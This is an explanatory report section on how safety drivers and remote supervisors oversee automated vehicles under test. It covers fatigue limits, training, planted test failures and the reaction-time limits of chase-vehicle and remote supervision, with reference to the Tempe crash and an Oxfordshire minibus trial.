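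### Shift limits and fatigue

A limit on working hours would not have prevented the Tempe crash. The driver had spent only 39 minutes on public roads that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Uber's limit of two hours between breaks is long compared with the 15 minutes in which much of the vigilance decrement appears in laboratory studies. Shorter stints could reduce sleepiness and dullness, but they would not stop a driver from watching television early in a stint.

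In addition to fixed limits, Waymo's framework has drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and a score of 6 or more prompts them to consider an extra break. Employers can move tired drivers to work off the road. When start times change, Waymo recommends gradually moving them later instead of earlier. The self-ratings don't count towards a driver's performance record, which is sensible because drivers who feared a penalty would have a reason to understate their sleepiness.

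In 2023, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst interviewed all six safety drivers from a trial of an automated minibus in Oxfordshire (*Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, 2024). On the first route, the drivers worked in pairs from 7:00 to 18:30 and swapped places every hour or two. Most thought the two-hour stints could be longer. None reported boredom or trouble concentrating, and the trial had no safety incidents or near misses over 12 weeks.

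These answers suggest that experienced drivers find the work tolerable. But the six drivers had applied for the job, felt lucky to get it and usually did it only two days a week. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure eye movements or takeover times. People are often poor judges of their own alertness, so the interviews are weak evidence that longer stints would be safe.

### Selection and training

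Uber's driver had completed a three-week course, which included spotting jaywalking dummies on a closed track. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor in the crash. Better training can help a driver who is watching to recognise a failure sooner, but it wouldn't have helped much here unless it changed her behaviour when nobody was checking.

The British minibus drivers had less than two full days of training. They started on a disused runway, spent a morning in a classroom and then practised on the route, where they could qualify after two laps in the driver's seat. All six had driven buses for 4 to 16 years, and the company had considered their collision and complaint records. Flower and colleagues conclude that experienced bus drivers can move into the job quickly and safely. The study had only six drivers and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of their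 good record came from experience and how much from easy roads or capable software.

The drivers also changed when they took over as they gained experience with the automation. At first, they did so for minor reasons, such as when the bus came close to the kerb. By the second route, one said he took over only once or twice per circuit. On one trip, the bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout, and the driver did not take control immediately because the bus usually corrected itself. His trust was reasonable given its usual behaviour, but it delayed his response to a real failure.

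SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known as J3018, is the engineering society's current advice on training safety drivers and testing on public roads. A 2015 edition already covered training and oversight, so the industry had voluntary guidance on both before the Tempe crash.

Favaro and colleagues object to the 2020 edition's suggestion that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. Like Koopman and Osyk, they warn that drivers may become less attentive as the software improves. A driver of a mature prototype may need less practice with sudden steering errors but more help to stay attentive.

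### Planted test events

Deliberately causing failures on a public road to measure how often drivers miss them would put other people at risk, and no company appears to have published results from doing so during ordinary test shifts. Waymo's closest equivalent is a system that gives drivers spoken prompts when they have had little to do. The driver might have to answer a question about traffic conditions by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A driver who misses a prompt can be given another, and missing that one can lead to a call from support staff or an instruction to pull over.

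These prompts can reveal a driver who is asleep or unresponsive. They are much less useful for testing whether the driver would notice that the car is about to run a red light, because a sound signals when to respond. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which such tasks improved driving and, for a short time, alertness.

A company could plant real failures on a closed track that its drivers visit during normal shifts. To have a good chance of detecting that a safeguard halves the miss rate from 20% to 10%, it would need about 200 failures with the safeguard and 200 without. If 50 drivers each faced one planted failure a month, the test would take eight months. Even if drivers expected failures on the track, comparing results with and without the safeguard could be useful.

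### Supervision from outside the car

In 2026, Tesla ran robotaxis in Austin with no safety monitor inside but with chase vehicles following them, and Nuro removed its onboard drivers in November. No published study appears to have compared how many failures the same person catches from inside a car and from a chase vehicle or a remote screen.

An observer in a chase vehicle can see the self-driving car drift out of its lane or run a red light. But the car may block their view of a pedestrian directly in front of it, and they can't feel it start to brake. They also need a way to stop it. At 45 mph, each half-second of delay in sending and carrying out a stop command adds 10 metres to how far the car travels before it starts braking.

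In the Tempe crash, the car's forward-facing cameras first showed the pedestrian about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators at the site found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested. Even without transmission delay, a remote supervisor watching that video would have had about 0.9 seconds to react before it was too late to stop, while an attentive driver in the car would have had at least 2.6 seconds. Modern cameras probably show more at night, so the gap may now be smaller. A reviewer who judged the driver from the Tempe video alone would also have underestimated how early she could have seen the pedestrian.

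Remote assistants who can only advise the car, like those Waymo described in 2020, may be enough when the car detects that it needs help, but they offer little protection when it misses a failure that must be corrected within seconds. The SAE guidance does not address this problem because it covers only test drivers inside the vehicle.

One person supervising several cars has even less time to catch a silent failure. Suppose a supervisor watches four video feeds in turn, for 2 seconds each. The supervisor would miss half of the failures that are visible for 2 seconds before it is too late to act, and a quarter of those visible for 4 seconds. The real miss rates would be higher, because these figures assume that the supervisor recognises every failure instantly. The models of shared supervision described earlier don't cover this problem.

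A company could compare remote supervisors with onboard safety drivers without removing the drivers from the cars. The remote supervisors would watch live video of the same drives, some following one car and others several, and press a button whenever they would have stopped a car. The button would have no effect on the car. The company could then introduce failures deliberately on a closed track and compare how many each group caught and how much time they had left to act.
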